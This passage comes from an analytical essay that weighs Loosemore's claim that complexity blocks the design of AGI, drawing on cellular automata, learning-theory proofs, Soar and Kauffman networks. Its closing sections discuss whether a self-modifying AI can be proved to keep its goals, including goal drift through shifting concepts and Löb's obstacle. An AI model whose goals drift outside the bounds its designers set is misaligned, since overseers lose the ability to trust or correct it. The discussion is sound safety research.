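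Yamins also showed how to construct a working rule for any pattern that passes, although the agents may need to see a little further than the test requires. This completely solved the inverse problem within this model, since a designer can find out whether a target is possible and get a rule if it is. But the model covers only fixed patterns in one dimension, not tasks like finding a majority, where the right answer depends on how the line started.

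Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Nagpal brought the idea to physical robots in 2014, inspired by termites, which build large mounds without a leader. The user supplies a picture of a structure made of blocks, and a compiler looks for one-way routes over the building site that let robots reach every place where a block has to go. Each robot follows the routes, carries one block at a time and can climb only one block's height. It adds its block where the heights of the neighbouring stacks satisfy a simple condition, which prevents the team from creating steps too high for the robots to climb or gaps they cannot fill.

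The robots do not communicate or track how much of the structure is finished. They can start at different times and get in each other's way, so the order in which they place the blocks varies between runs. The researchers nevertheless proved that the finished structure will always match the picture, for any number of robots, and demonstrated the system with three physical robots. The compiler cannot find suitable routes for every shape, and it rejects a shape if there are none.

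These compilers show that local rules can be derived from a chosen global result. Loosemore could correctly answer, as he could about von Neumann's self-copying machine, that these systems are not complex in his sense because their designers allow only interactions they can reason about. But the robots show that designers can guarantee a result without being able to predict the system's behaviour in detail. The robots will finish the same building even though nobody can predict which of them will lay the twentieth block.

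### Training local rules

In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues published a method that needs neither a compiler nor a population of competing rules. *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (2023) describes how it works:

1. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four of them give its colour and opacity. The others have no assigned meaning, so training can put them to use as signals or memory.
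2. The rule is a small neural network, which is the same for every cell. It takes in numbers from the cell and its neighbours, and calculates how to change the cell's own numbers. About 8,000 adjustable weights determine what it does.
3. The program starts with one live cell and applies the rule several dozen times.
4. It compares the result with a target picture, such as an emoji of a lizard, and adds up the squared differences. This total is the loss.
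5. It works backwards through all the steps to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. This calculation is called backpropagation.
6. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and goes back to step 3. It does this thousands of times.

A much smaller example shows what the calculation provides. Take a row of cells that each hold one number, with a 1 in the first cell and 0 everywhere else. At every step, each cell adds *w* times its left neighbour's number to its own. After two steps the third cell holds *w*². Suppose that the designer wants it to hold 0.25 and starts with *w* = 1. The loss is then

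(*w*² − 0.25)² = 0.5625

and its slope is 4*w*(*w*² − 0.25), or 3. The slope is positive, so *w* should be smaller. Moving *w* by a tenth of the slope takes it to 0.7, and the loss drops to about 0.058. Another step takes *w* to about 0.63 and the loss to about 0.023. Further steps bring *w* ever closer to 0.5, which is the right answer.

Here the designer could have solved *w*² = 0.25 directly. With 8,000 weights and dozens of steps, nobody can solve the equations, but the program can still calculate the slopes. A genetic algorithm uses only a score for each rule. Backpropagation calculates which way to change each of the 8,000 weights, using as much computation as a few ordinary runs. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) calls backpropagation the most reliable way to train these automata.

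The rules do what they were trained to do, sometimes too literally. When Mordvintsev's group trained cells only to match a picture after a certain number of steps, some of the pictures kept growing afterwards or fell apart. The group then continued training on pictures that had already grown, so that the cells also learned to preserve them. When the researchers erased parts of the pictures during training, the cells learned to grow them back. *Generative Adversarial Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) describes a follow-up project that used nearly the same training for a task closer to finding a majority. The cells were arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit, and each had to identify the digit they formed together.

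Other targets involve action. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) reports training an automaton to balance a pole hinged to a cart by moving the cart left and right. *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) extends the method to solid objects and machines with working parts. A later review, *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), lists automata that reproduce the spots and stripes of animal skins, control modular robots, and solve puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

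These automata are not the best tools for most such jobs. Palm, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Neural Cellular Automata*, trained one to generate many different images. They found "a significant gap" between its performance and that of the leading image generators of the time, but it could repair its images after heavy damage.

A rule table made of yes-or-no entries, like Conway's, gives training no slope to follow, unlike a neural automaton, whose cells hold numbers that can change by tiny amounts. In 2025 Pietro Miotti and colleagues at Google avoided this problem with differentiable logic cellular automata. Their rule is a circuit of logic gates, and during training each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible operations on two inputs, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, *ab* behaves like AND and *a* + *b* − 2*ab* like exclusive OR, and both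 agree with the ordinary gates when *a* and *b* are exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

Miotti's group first trained the system on every possible arrangement of a Life cell and its eight neighbours, each paired with the correct next state, and training produced a circuit for Conway's rule. This target specified what each cell should do, much like the drawing of the glider. The group then specified only the final picture, and training produced circuits that grow a checkerboard, a lizard and a coloured letter. The checkerboard circuit also worked on a larger grid than the one used in training.

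### Loosemore's four features

The cells in these trained automata have memory and are nonlinear, but they lack the other two features. They all follow the same rule, and the rule stops changing when training ends. Crutchfield and colleagues mention work in which Sipper and Ruppin gave cells individual identity by evolving a separate rule for each cell in the ring. Some of the resulting automata matched the checkerboard rule on 149 cells. *Solving the Density Classification Task Using Cellular Automaton 184 with Memory* (2019) describes adding memory of earlier states to the traffic rule. None of these systems has all four features, because none has parts that keep adapting while it runs.

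Whether Loosemore was right that no engineer had tried therefore depends on which systems he meant. If he meant all artificial systems whose global behaviour can't be derived from their local rules, he was wrong, since the experiments on the majority task date from the 1990s. If he meant only systems with all four features, none of these cases contradicts him. But then the statement gives his argument very little support, because without any attempts he had no evidence that one would fail.

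### A proof that the problem is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a theorem to argue that nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by learning from human behaviour. This would go further than premise 3, because Loosemore objected to deriving mechanisms, while the theorem covers any method of learning, including methods nobody has invented yet.

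They call the engineer Dr Ingenia and define her task precisely. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. The samples contain no errors. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

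Here *s* is a situation described by *n* binary digits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in that situation. If people might give any of 10 replies out of 1,000, a program that picks at random will be right 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do a little better. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. She can fail on some attempts, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than such a power. The researchers also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists.

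The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample in the problem pairs a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either a short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly from the string, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to use the samples to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no method can do this in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, unless some assumptions that nearly all computer scientists accept are false.

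Now suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method of learning. She could run it many times on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the single digits as "behaviours", and test each resulting program on new samples. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will probably find a program that beats chance. Even if only one run in a hundred succeeds, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. If no short program beats chance, no run can find one. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method.

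They conclude from this that any AI produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations, however impressive it looks. They also argue that dividing the mind into separate abilities cannot help. If engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly combine the models, they would have a fast way to model the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* changes meaning. At first it stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can generate, because the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance might come from anywhere. The theorem therefore rules out a method that learns every such distribution, but not one that learns only the human distribution. Some of the distributions in the proof could, for instance,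 involve scrambling each situation with a secure code, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything as hard to learn.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof, with a few words changed, would show that computers cannot learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Such tasks are possible because the data have structure and the learning method suits it. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, without claiming that it is tractable.

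This objection is decisive against the theorem as a statement about people. Like Turing's theorem, the proof covers a whole class of problems and does not settle any particular case. Neural networks provide another example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, and so presumably intractable. People have since trained networks with billions of weights, including large language models, which predict human text far better than chance.

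Explaining behaviour is also hard in the worst case. *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) summarises theorems by Patricia Rich and colleagues about inferring the function or algorithm behind observed behaviour. The inference is intractable even with complete, error-free data and only fast algorithms to choose from. If the explanation can be any length, the inference can be uncomputable. Checking a proposed explanation against the data is much easier. This fits Loosemore's picture of science as guessing a mechanism and then testing it. But the theorems again cover every possible set of data, while scientists have to explain only the behaviour they find.

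In an article written for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either the accepted assumptions about hard problems are wrong or something almost infinitely unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the broadest form of the claim, that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any route. It does not affect the narrower claim about learning from samples, because evolution produced people without any human behaviour to copy.

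### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 is plausible as a claim about general methods. Nobody has a procedure that takes any description of global behaviour and returns local rules that produce it, and the hardness theorems are good evidence that no fast one exists. But Loosemore needed the premise to hold for the particular system a designer is trying to build. Yamins could derive a rule from any suitable pattern, and the robot builders could do the same for many structures. Where nobody could derive the rules, people found good ones by evolution or training after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

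In those searches, as in Conway's, a near miss gave useful information, something Loosemore had ruled out in his concept-builder story. A computer could also score each candidate quickly. A person designing a general intelligence would need a similar score, but deciding what it should measure is much harder than comparing a grid with a picture of a lizard.

A search also provides weaker assurance than a compiler does. The termite-inspired robots have been proved to finish the right structure, whereas an evolved or trained rule has usually only passed some tests. The block-expanding rules did well until they were tested on 999 cells. Wilson and Yudkowsky wanted to know before switching an AGI on that it would keep its goals, so for them, finding a mechanism that passed its tests would have solved only half of the inverse problem.

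## Whether intelligence belongs to this class of systems

Premise 2 is that every workable general intelligence would have tangled parts. The only general intelligence anyone could examine in 2008 was the human one, so Loosemore needed a way to tell from a system's parts whether the system was likely to be complex.

### Four features of the parts

In an essay of April 2008, Loosemore gave such a test by asking whether the parts have memory, development, individual identity and deep nonlinearity. Memory counts whether it reaches back fifteen minutes or a million years. Identity matters if the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, not just on their types.

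In a linear system, the effects of separate inputs add up. Sorting is nonlinear by this standard. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) both sort to (1, 2), and adding the two results gives (2, 4), but adding the lists before sorting gives (3, 3). Loosemore did not say how far a function must depart from linearity to count as "deeply" nonlinear.

Here is how four systems do on the test:

| System | Memory | Development | Identity | Nonlinearity |
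|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets around a star | no | no | no | yes |
| Merge sort | yes | no | no | yes |
| An ecology | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A learning mind | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Gravity is nonlinear because it weakens with the square of the distance. But a planet's acceleration depends only on where the other bodies are now, the law of gravity never changes, and any body with the Earth's mass, position and velocity would follow the Earth's orbit. Merge sort stores partly sorted lists, but it always follows the same steps and handles every 7 the same way.

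In a forest, squirrels remember where they buried nuts, species evolve, and wolves treat members of their own pack differently from strangers. The system is also nonlinear, since doubling the numbers of both foxes and rabbits roughly quadruples how often they meet. A child has similar properties. She remembers, forms concepts she could not have formed a year earlier, knows her mother from other women, and may reverse what she was about to do when she hears the word "not". Loosemore's questions, however, are about the parts of a mind, and nobody knows which parts matter. Neurons probably meet his criteria, since their connections change with experience, each has its own particular connections, and they fire only above a threshold.

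The two systems without all four features are the two that people understand best, which counts in favour of the test. Loosemore went further and wrote of systems with all four, "You will not find any that are understood." Ecology is a doubtful case. During the First World War, when there was less fishing in the Adriatic, predatory fish made up a larger share of the catch. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this in 1926 with two equations for the number of prey, *x*, and of predators, *y*:

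d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *my*

Prey multiply at rate *a* and predators die at rate *m*, while *b* and *c* measure how much each meeting reduces the prey and increases the predators. Dividing the first equation by *x* gives the prey's growth rate per head, *a* − *by*. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, and over a full cycle the prey population returns to where it started, so this rate must average zero. The average number of predators is therefore *a*/*b*, and the same reasoning gives an average of *m*/*c* prey. Fishing that removes both kinds at rate *f* changes these averages to (*a* − *f*)/*b* and (*m* + *f*)/*c*, so less fishing means more predators and fewer prey.

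Later ecologists have doubted that this fully explains the Adriatic catches, and the model leaves out memory, development and identity. It still shows that someone can derive a useful large-scale law for a system whose parts have all four features. But Volterra was explaining an ecology that already existed, not designing one.

### Ed Porter's counterexamples

Ed Porter was the member of the agi list who objected that many AI programs already had all four features. When he first answered the essay, on 23 April 2008, he admitted that he could not immediately think of an example and asked the list for help. By the next day he had several candidates, including Soar, LIDA and Google's search system.

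Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, stores its knowledge as if-then rules. When its rules do not settle what to do next, it treats this as a separate problem and saves the solution as a new rule. In LIDA, which Stan Franklin's group developed at the University of Memphis, many small processes compete for the whole system's attention, and the system learns from whatever wins. Porter said that Google's system had adapted its indexes for about ten years, could tell individual users apart, and had stayed "remarkably stable".

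Loosemore replied that he had never said narrow AI could not work. He had claimed that nobody could extend narrow systems into an AGI. Researchers, he argued, had hidden the effects of complexity by "mollycoddling" their programs: they ran them only briefly, kept them out of general environments and did not let them work out the meanings of their own symbols. In a full AGI, left to itself for a lifetime, those effects would dominate.

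Porter pointed out that the essay contained no such limit and had invited readers to look at any natural or engineered system. He also denied that all his examples were narrow, since Soar and LIDA each use one architecture for many kinds of problem. His main complaint was that Loosemore had not said how large a system had to be, or how much of each feature it needed, before design became impossible. As far as he could see, Loosemore had only a hunch. Porter accepted that complexity might become a serious problem in very large systems. He had long thought that the hardest part of building a human-level AI, apart from getting the hardware and programming tools, would be making everything work together automatically.

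Google's system is a weaker counterexample than Porter thought. Its best-known part, PageRank, gives each web page a small fixed score plus a share of the scores of the pages that link to it. This calculation is linear. In the standard version, pages pass on 85 per cent of their scores in each round, so an error in the starting scores shrinks to about 0.03 per cent of its original size after 50 rounds. Although billions of pages affect one another, the designers could prove that the scores would settle. Porter's examples of nonlinearity, such as the handling of word forms, came from other parts of the system. Google's engineers also watched and adjusted the system constantly, so Loosemore could fairly call it mollycoddled.

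Soar is a better test, and its history partly supports both men. Soar has to check its rules against the current situation, and some of the rules it learned took so long to check that learning made it slower. Loosemore predicted a similar problem in the posts he collected in 2006, writing that a Bayesian system might run comfortably on a few well-structured pieces of knowledge "until it gradually seizes up". But Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom traced Soar's slowdown to its cause and in 1990 proposed restricting the kinds of rule it could learn. In 1995 Robert Doorenbos described a faster way of checking rules, which let programs learn more than 100,000 of them without slowing down much. So engineers can sometimes find and fix the cause of a fault that appears only as a system learns.

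Loosemore's reply protected premise 2 from all of Porter's examples but left it with very little support. In the essay's version of the claim, one well-understood system with the four features would have refuted it. After the reply, the claim covered only machines that nobody had built. Loosemore could attribute any success short of AGI to mollycoddling and count any failure as evidence for the claim.

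The claim was still testable in principle, because someone could refute it by building an AGI by ordinary methods. But Loosemore wanted to warn people before they spent decades trying. He had also told the blogger who reviewed his chapter that, if he was right, researchers "would never come across any clear evidence" of it. They could always tell themselves that the problem was harder than they had thought and needed more work.

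Loosemore could have proposed an earlier test, since researchers can remove the protection a little at a time. They could run a program for a day, then a month, then a year, letting it form more and more of its own concepts. If he was right, its performance should get worse in ways that are increasingly hard to explain. This could happen if a machine builds new concepts out of old ones and each layer is only 99 per cent as reliable as the one below, because half the reliability would be gone after 69 layers. But a machine that checks its concepts against the world and discards the bad ones need not get worse at all. If engineers kept finding and fixing the causes of any decline, as they did with Soar, premise 2 would look less likely long before anyone had an AGI.

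Loosemore offered the history of AI as evidence, saying that fifty years of failure were exactly what one would expect if his argument was right. But failure would also be expected if, for example, computers had been too slow. Suppose such a history was 90 per cent likely if he was right and 60 per cent likely if he was wrong. Someone who had given him an even chance of being right should then have raised that figure to only 60 per cent.

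### Working software that nobody can fully predict

The commenter who said that programmers manage without predicting their programs jokingly compared Loosemore's discovery to the news that perpetual motion is impossible, with experts meeting to discuss what this means for the energy industry. He thought people could occasionally prove a subroutine correct, but not a whole system.

This works for programmers partly because most faults involve only a few things at once. A program with 40 on-off settings has 2⁴⁰ configurations, or about 1.1 trillion. Nobody can test them all, but nine well-chosen configurations are enough to include every combination of on and off for every pair of settings. In 2004, Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that, in several kinds of software, including a browser and medical devices, one condition or a combination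 of two triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six.

Loosemore could answer that minds differ from ordinary software. In his concept-builder example, intelligence depends on the balance among all the competing units, so a fault might appear only when hundreds of them are in a particular state, and testing pairs of units would not find it. The success of ordinary software therefore does not refute premise 2, but it does show that unpredictability alone is not enough to prevent successful design. Loosemore also needed to show that many parts of a mind have to be right at the same time.

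Brain injuries suggest that this is only partly true. Damage to a small area on the underside of the brain can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise most objects, read and hold a conversation. Such selective losses would be surprising if everything depended on a delicate balance across the whole brain. In a 2010 chapter, Loosemore and Harley questioned how much psychologists can learn from knowing where in the brain something happens. But selective losses are evidence against such a brain-wide balance even if nobody knows how the damaged area worked.

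### Simon's watchmakers

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a general reason to expect separable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. Whenever a customer interrupts, the unfinished assembly on the bench falls apart. Tempus puts each watch together in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

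Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a piece. Tempus will add all 1,000 pieces without interruption in only about four of every 100,000 attempts, and on average has to add about 2.3 million pieces to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 units, but each takes fewer than 11 additions on average, for a total of about 1,170. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast, though Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000. Simon thought evolution would produce systems made of stable units for the same reason.

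He called such systems nearly decomposable because interactions within each unit are much stronger than those between units. One of his examples was heat in a building. If a building had two rooms, each divided into two cubicles by a thin partition, the temperature difference between the cubicles in a room might halve every minute while the difference between the rooms fell by 1 per cent. After ten minutes, the difference between cubicles would have almost vanished, but about 90 per cent of the difference between rooms would remain. An engineer could therefore study one room by itself over a few minutes, and over several hours could treat each room as having a single temperature.

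If minds are like this, researchers can study one part at a time and learn something true about it. Loosemore rejected this approach in his 2013 manifesto, arguing that separate models of each mental ability would never fit together. Simon's story does not prove him wrong, because the watch pieces have no effect on one another until someone joins them, while the parts of a brain evolve and develop together. A weak connection can also have a large effect if the system is nonlinear. A little smoke under a door hardly changes the temperature of the next room, but it can set off the sprinklers. Loosemore's 1 per cent of apparently pointless mechanisms could have large effects in the same way.

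Simon also conceded that if some important complex systems are not built from stable units, people might largely fail to notice or understand them. Loosemore could say that this is what he was worried about. But he would then have to explain how evolution built a mind without such units, when Simon's calculation suggests that it would have taken far longer. Most plausibly, the truth is somewhere in between, and researchers can partly separate the mind's parts but will misjudge some of the connections at first.

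### What complexity theory predicts

Michael Wilson and Yudkowsky objected to complexity theory, which Loosemore was relying on. In September 2005 Wilson wrote that it had produced "a vast amount of hype", a little interesting mathematics and very few useful predictions about anything else. He quoted a critic who said that Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* would have been fine under the title "Fun With Graph Paper". Wilson said that his opinion came from the science press and that evidence could easily change it, but that nobody had answered Yudkowsky's request for one useful example.

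Yudkowsky turned the complaint into two blog posts in August 2007. In *The Futility of Emergence* he accepted the phrase "emerges from" when it introduces a specific model, as in the claim that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum theory. He objected to calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained it. Everything larger than a quark is emergent in this sense, so the statement rules nothing out. He suggested deleting the word from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes.

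Three days later he published *Say Not "Complexity"*, about a conversation with Marcello, who later worked with him on AI theory. Yudkowsky had asked how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began listing things the AI would need "complexity" to do, and Yudkowsky told him not to use the word. The two later agreed to say "magic" whenever they did not understand a step, because nobody would mistake that for an explanation. Yudkowsky granted that complexity is not a useless concept and has several mathematical definitions, but he objected to using the word to skip over a mystery.

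Readers replied that "emergent" can rule things out. For example, a traffic jam might have a single cause, such as a crash further up the road, or it might come from many drivers braking a little too hard. Someone who calls the jam emergent is making the modest prediction that nobody will find a crash. Loosemore used the idea in a similar way, to claim that a particular method of building intelligence would fail. He did not claim that complexity explains intelligence. His kind of claim can be useful even if it suggests no better method, just as the law that forbids perpetual motion saves inventors time without telling them how to build an engine.

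However, that law is precise and well supported by evidence, and Loosemore's rule was neither. In his 2006 collection, Loosemore also wrote that systems with very different local rules often show the same global patterns. This is in tension with his argument, because if it were reliably true, designers could predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing the details of its parts. Goertzel, who was sympathetic to complexity theory, looked back at this hope in *Life Is Complexicated* (2015) and concluded that phase transitions, small-world networks and similar discoveries had become part of the language of science, but were common phenomena rather than laws. This partly helps Loosemore's case, because it leaves designers without general laws to use, but it also leaves him without a general law for predicting when design will fail.

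A later blog post, *On Complexity Science*, makes the same complaint in an imaginary conversation. A spokesperson for the field says its researchers simulate toy models and usually conclude that something is hard to predict. Asked whether the field can predict anything, the spokesperson cites the economic complexity index, which Hidalgo and Hausmann derived from network theory, and says it predicts economic growth better than any other measure. Another contributor to the discussion says treating problems as networks has often helped them.

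There is an example closer to Loosemore's subject. In 1969 the biologist Stuart Kauffman began to study random networks of on-off units as a model of how genes control one another. Each unit takes inputs from *K* others, and has its own randomly filled table that determines when it switches on. Let *p* be the proportion of "on" entries in the tables. If one unit changes, about *K* others receive a different input and look up a different entry. Two randomly chosen entries differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so one change causes on average this many more at the next step:

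2*Kp*(1 − *p*)

Disturbances usually die out if the result is below 1 and tend to spread through the network if it is above 1. With evenly mixed tables, the threshold is two inputs per unit. With tables that are 90 per cent "on", units can have five inputs each and the network still settles down, because the result is 0.9.

The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau derived this threshold in 1986. It is the kind of answer Porter wanted from Loosemore, a limit on how tangled a network can be before it becomes unstable. A designer who wants stability can use it to choose *K* and *p*. Kauffman's networks are thus good evidence against the complaint that nobody can predict anything about complex systems. But they are only weak evidence about minds, because their units lack adaptation, one of Loosemore's four features, and because stability is a much simpler target than intelligence.

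### Landgrebe and Smith's stronger conclusion

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that complexity makes AGI mathematically impossible. They published their book in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. In the foreword, they say that engineers will never build a machine that matches even the general abilities of crows.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence depends on a complex system and that nobody can model such a system on a computer. Their argument needs two further assumptions, which the foreword sets out: the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human system in software, and an emulation needs a mathematical model that can predict how the system will behave. They compare hopes for AGI to hopes for a perpetual motion machine. They think overcoming the modelling obstacle would take a mathematical discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite Feynman and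 Heisenberg, who they say concluded that no such advance is possible.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Nobody may now know how to model complex systems fully, but that does not mean no method can exist. Rapaport argues that they offer no proof of impossibility comparable to Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. He also notes that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority, call complex systems "algorithmic" and reject the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

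Rapaport also objects that an AGI does not need a perfect model of anything. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying its internal steps in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Many AI researchers want only simulation. People drive, hold conversations and deal with emergencies using incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes. A self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be an improvement even if nobody could prove it safe. Rapaport adds that a model has to leave things out to be usable, since a creature that considered everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

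Some tasks do demand more accuracy than a rough model can give, as Landgrebe and Smith could point out, but if a task requires perfect prediction, humans are no better off than machines. A reviewer of their book made a related point about hurricanes. Forecasters may never be able to say weeks ahead exactly where a particular storm will come ashore, but they can still build a model that produces realistic hurricanes. Similarly, a machine might have human-level intelligence without predicting what any particular person will do. The reviewer also thought that computer simulations, including the Game of Life, can arguably have the features that Landgrebe and Smith use to define complexity.

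Rapaport's objections refute the claim of mathematical impossibility. They are much weaker against Loosemore, who never said that a complex system could not run on a computer. Landgrebe and Smith require the builder to have a model that predicts the finished system, whereas Loosemore thought the builder could instead try many mechanisms and observe what they did.

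## Whether a complex AI system can be guaranteed to keep its goals

A builder who tries many mechanisms and keeps one that seems to work has no proof of how it will behave later. This mattered to Yudkowsky, who wanted to be sure in advance that his AI would be friendly to people. In his message of 7 September 2005, Loosemore told him that "absolutely guaranteeing" this was impossible, and called the point a "vital corollary" of his main argument. If the AGI systems that work are complex, nobody can derive their behaviour from their design or prove that they will stay friendly. He added that "other indications" of friendliness were a different matter, but did not say what these might be.

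In one sense Loosemore was obviously right, because nobody has an absolute guarantee even about a bridge. The beam equation assumes that the steel is sound. The corollary is interesting only if complexity rules out even a proof that depends on such assumptions. That would require friendliness to be one of the regularities that nobody can derive, but premise 1 is only that some such regularities exist. Loosemore repeated the corollary word for word in 2006, just above the postscript in which he conceded that a Bayesian AGI might not be complex. If it were not, the corollary would give no reason to doubt a guarantee about it.

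### Wilson's reply

On 20 September 2005, Wilson set out his position in twelve points. He thought it roughly matched that of Yudkowsky's institute. He wanted a proof because he expected an AGI's goals to change unpredictably unless its designers tightly constrained them. He also thought that people who feel confident something will work but have no technical argument for it are usually wrong.

He wanted to prove only that the AGI's goals, which he called its optimisation targets, would stay within bounds, and he agreed that predicting much more than that would be impossible. Inside those bounds he was happy to have "all kinds of emergence", though he expected less of it than most people did.

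He planned to combine rational components in a framework that restricted how they interact, so that the whole would stay rational too. This restriction excluded most of the techniques he thought powerful, including genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own wiring. These techniques usually perform well but do not reliably satisfy constraints. At first he thought no practical design could do without them. After some research he believed he had found acceptable replacements, but he offered this only as a personal opinion.

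The framework that combines the components matters as much as the components themselves. Suppose three components each rank three plans consistently, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. If they decide by majority vote, the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it has no consistent preference even though every component does. Wilson's claim can therefore hold only for some frameworks, and he did not describe his framework.

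He thought verification was probably possible with unlimited computing power. Nobody knew whether any practical design could meet the requirements, and he was not aware of anyone else working on the question. If no practical design could meet them, he would agree to go ahead with the best unverified methods, perhaps after finding ways to enhance human intelligence first. But he thought people dismissed the problem too quickly to get on with the "fun stuff" of designing AGIs. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky similarly called it "disrespectful to human ingenuity" to write off such a challenge without studying it in detail.

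Wilson wished that a verified design were the only way to build an AGI, because he expected a machine built by emergence to be hostile to human goals. He and Loosemore agreed that such a machine could not be guaranteed to keep its goals. Wilson concluded that nobody should build one, while Loosemore thought people should look for weaker evidence that it would keep them.

Wilson also separated the question of whether an AGI will keep its goals from the question of which goals it should have. He was sceptical of Yudkowsky's answers to the second but supported his work on the first. A proof that an AGI's goals will never change does not help if those goals are bad. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* raises a similar worry that institutions made very stable by AGI might threaten humanity's future if their values were badly chosen and too inflexible.

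### A provable property of an unpredictable program

Wilson's plan makes sense only if people can prove one property of a system while most of its behaviour remains unpredictable. Programmers do this with invariants, which are statements that are true when a program starts and that no step of the program can make false.

A program keeps 16 accounts with 100 coins in each. At every step it reads the next 15 cells in the column below the starting cell of rule 30, an elementary cellular automaton whose pattern looks random. Four cells give the number of the account that pays, four give the account that receives, and seven give an amount from 0 to 127. The program moves that amount if the payer has enough coins, and otherwise does nothing.

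Nobody knows a shortcut for finding out which account will be the richest after a trillion steps. But it is easy to prove that the total will always be 1,600 and that no balance will ever be negative. Both statements are true at the start. Suppose that they are true before some step, when the payer has *p* coins, the receiver has *q* and the amount is *a*. The coins move only if *a* is no larger than *p*, so *p* − *a* is not negative, and neither is *q* + *a*. The total stays the same because

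(*p* − *a*) + (*q* + *a*) = *p* + *q*

If the payer and the receiver are the same account, nothing changes. So no step can make either statement false, and no account can ever hold more than 1,600 coins.

The proof does not depend on Rule 30. It would still hold if a programmer replaced Rule 30 with a chess program, an AGI or a thief who wants all the coins, as long as the replacement could only request transfers. The programmer could also add an operation that splits one account's coins among several others. If each operation keeps the total the same, so does any sequence of them, which is what Wilson wanted for rational components. The corollary is therefore false as a general statement about complex systems.

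It is harder to do the same for goals. Suppose a designer stores the goal "keep people safe" in memory that no other part of the machine can alter. The text will provably never change, but the machine has to learn what counts as a person and as safe, and if those concepts shift, its behaviour will shift too. In 2005 Loosemore described his argument as a more general version of the grounding problem, the problem of how a machine's symbols come to refer to things in the world. He expected most of an AGI's complexity to lie in the machinery that connects symbols to things. If he was right, a designer could prove that the words of a goal stay fixed without knowing what they will come to mean.

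Before a machine that rewrites itself accepts a new version, it should check that the new version will also accept only safe rewrites. If the new version uses the same rules of proof, this check relies on everything those rules can prove being true. But a theorem published by Martin Löb in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found some partial ways around it. A designer can also avoid it by keeping one checker permanently fixed, but then the machine can never improve that checker.

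### Goals held in place by many weak constraints

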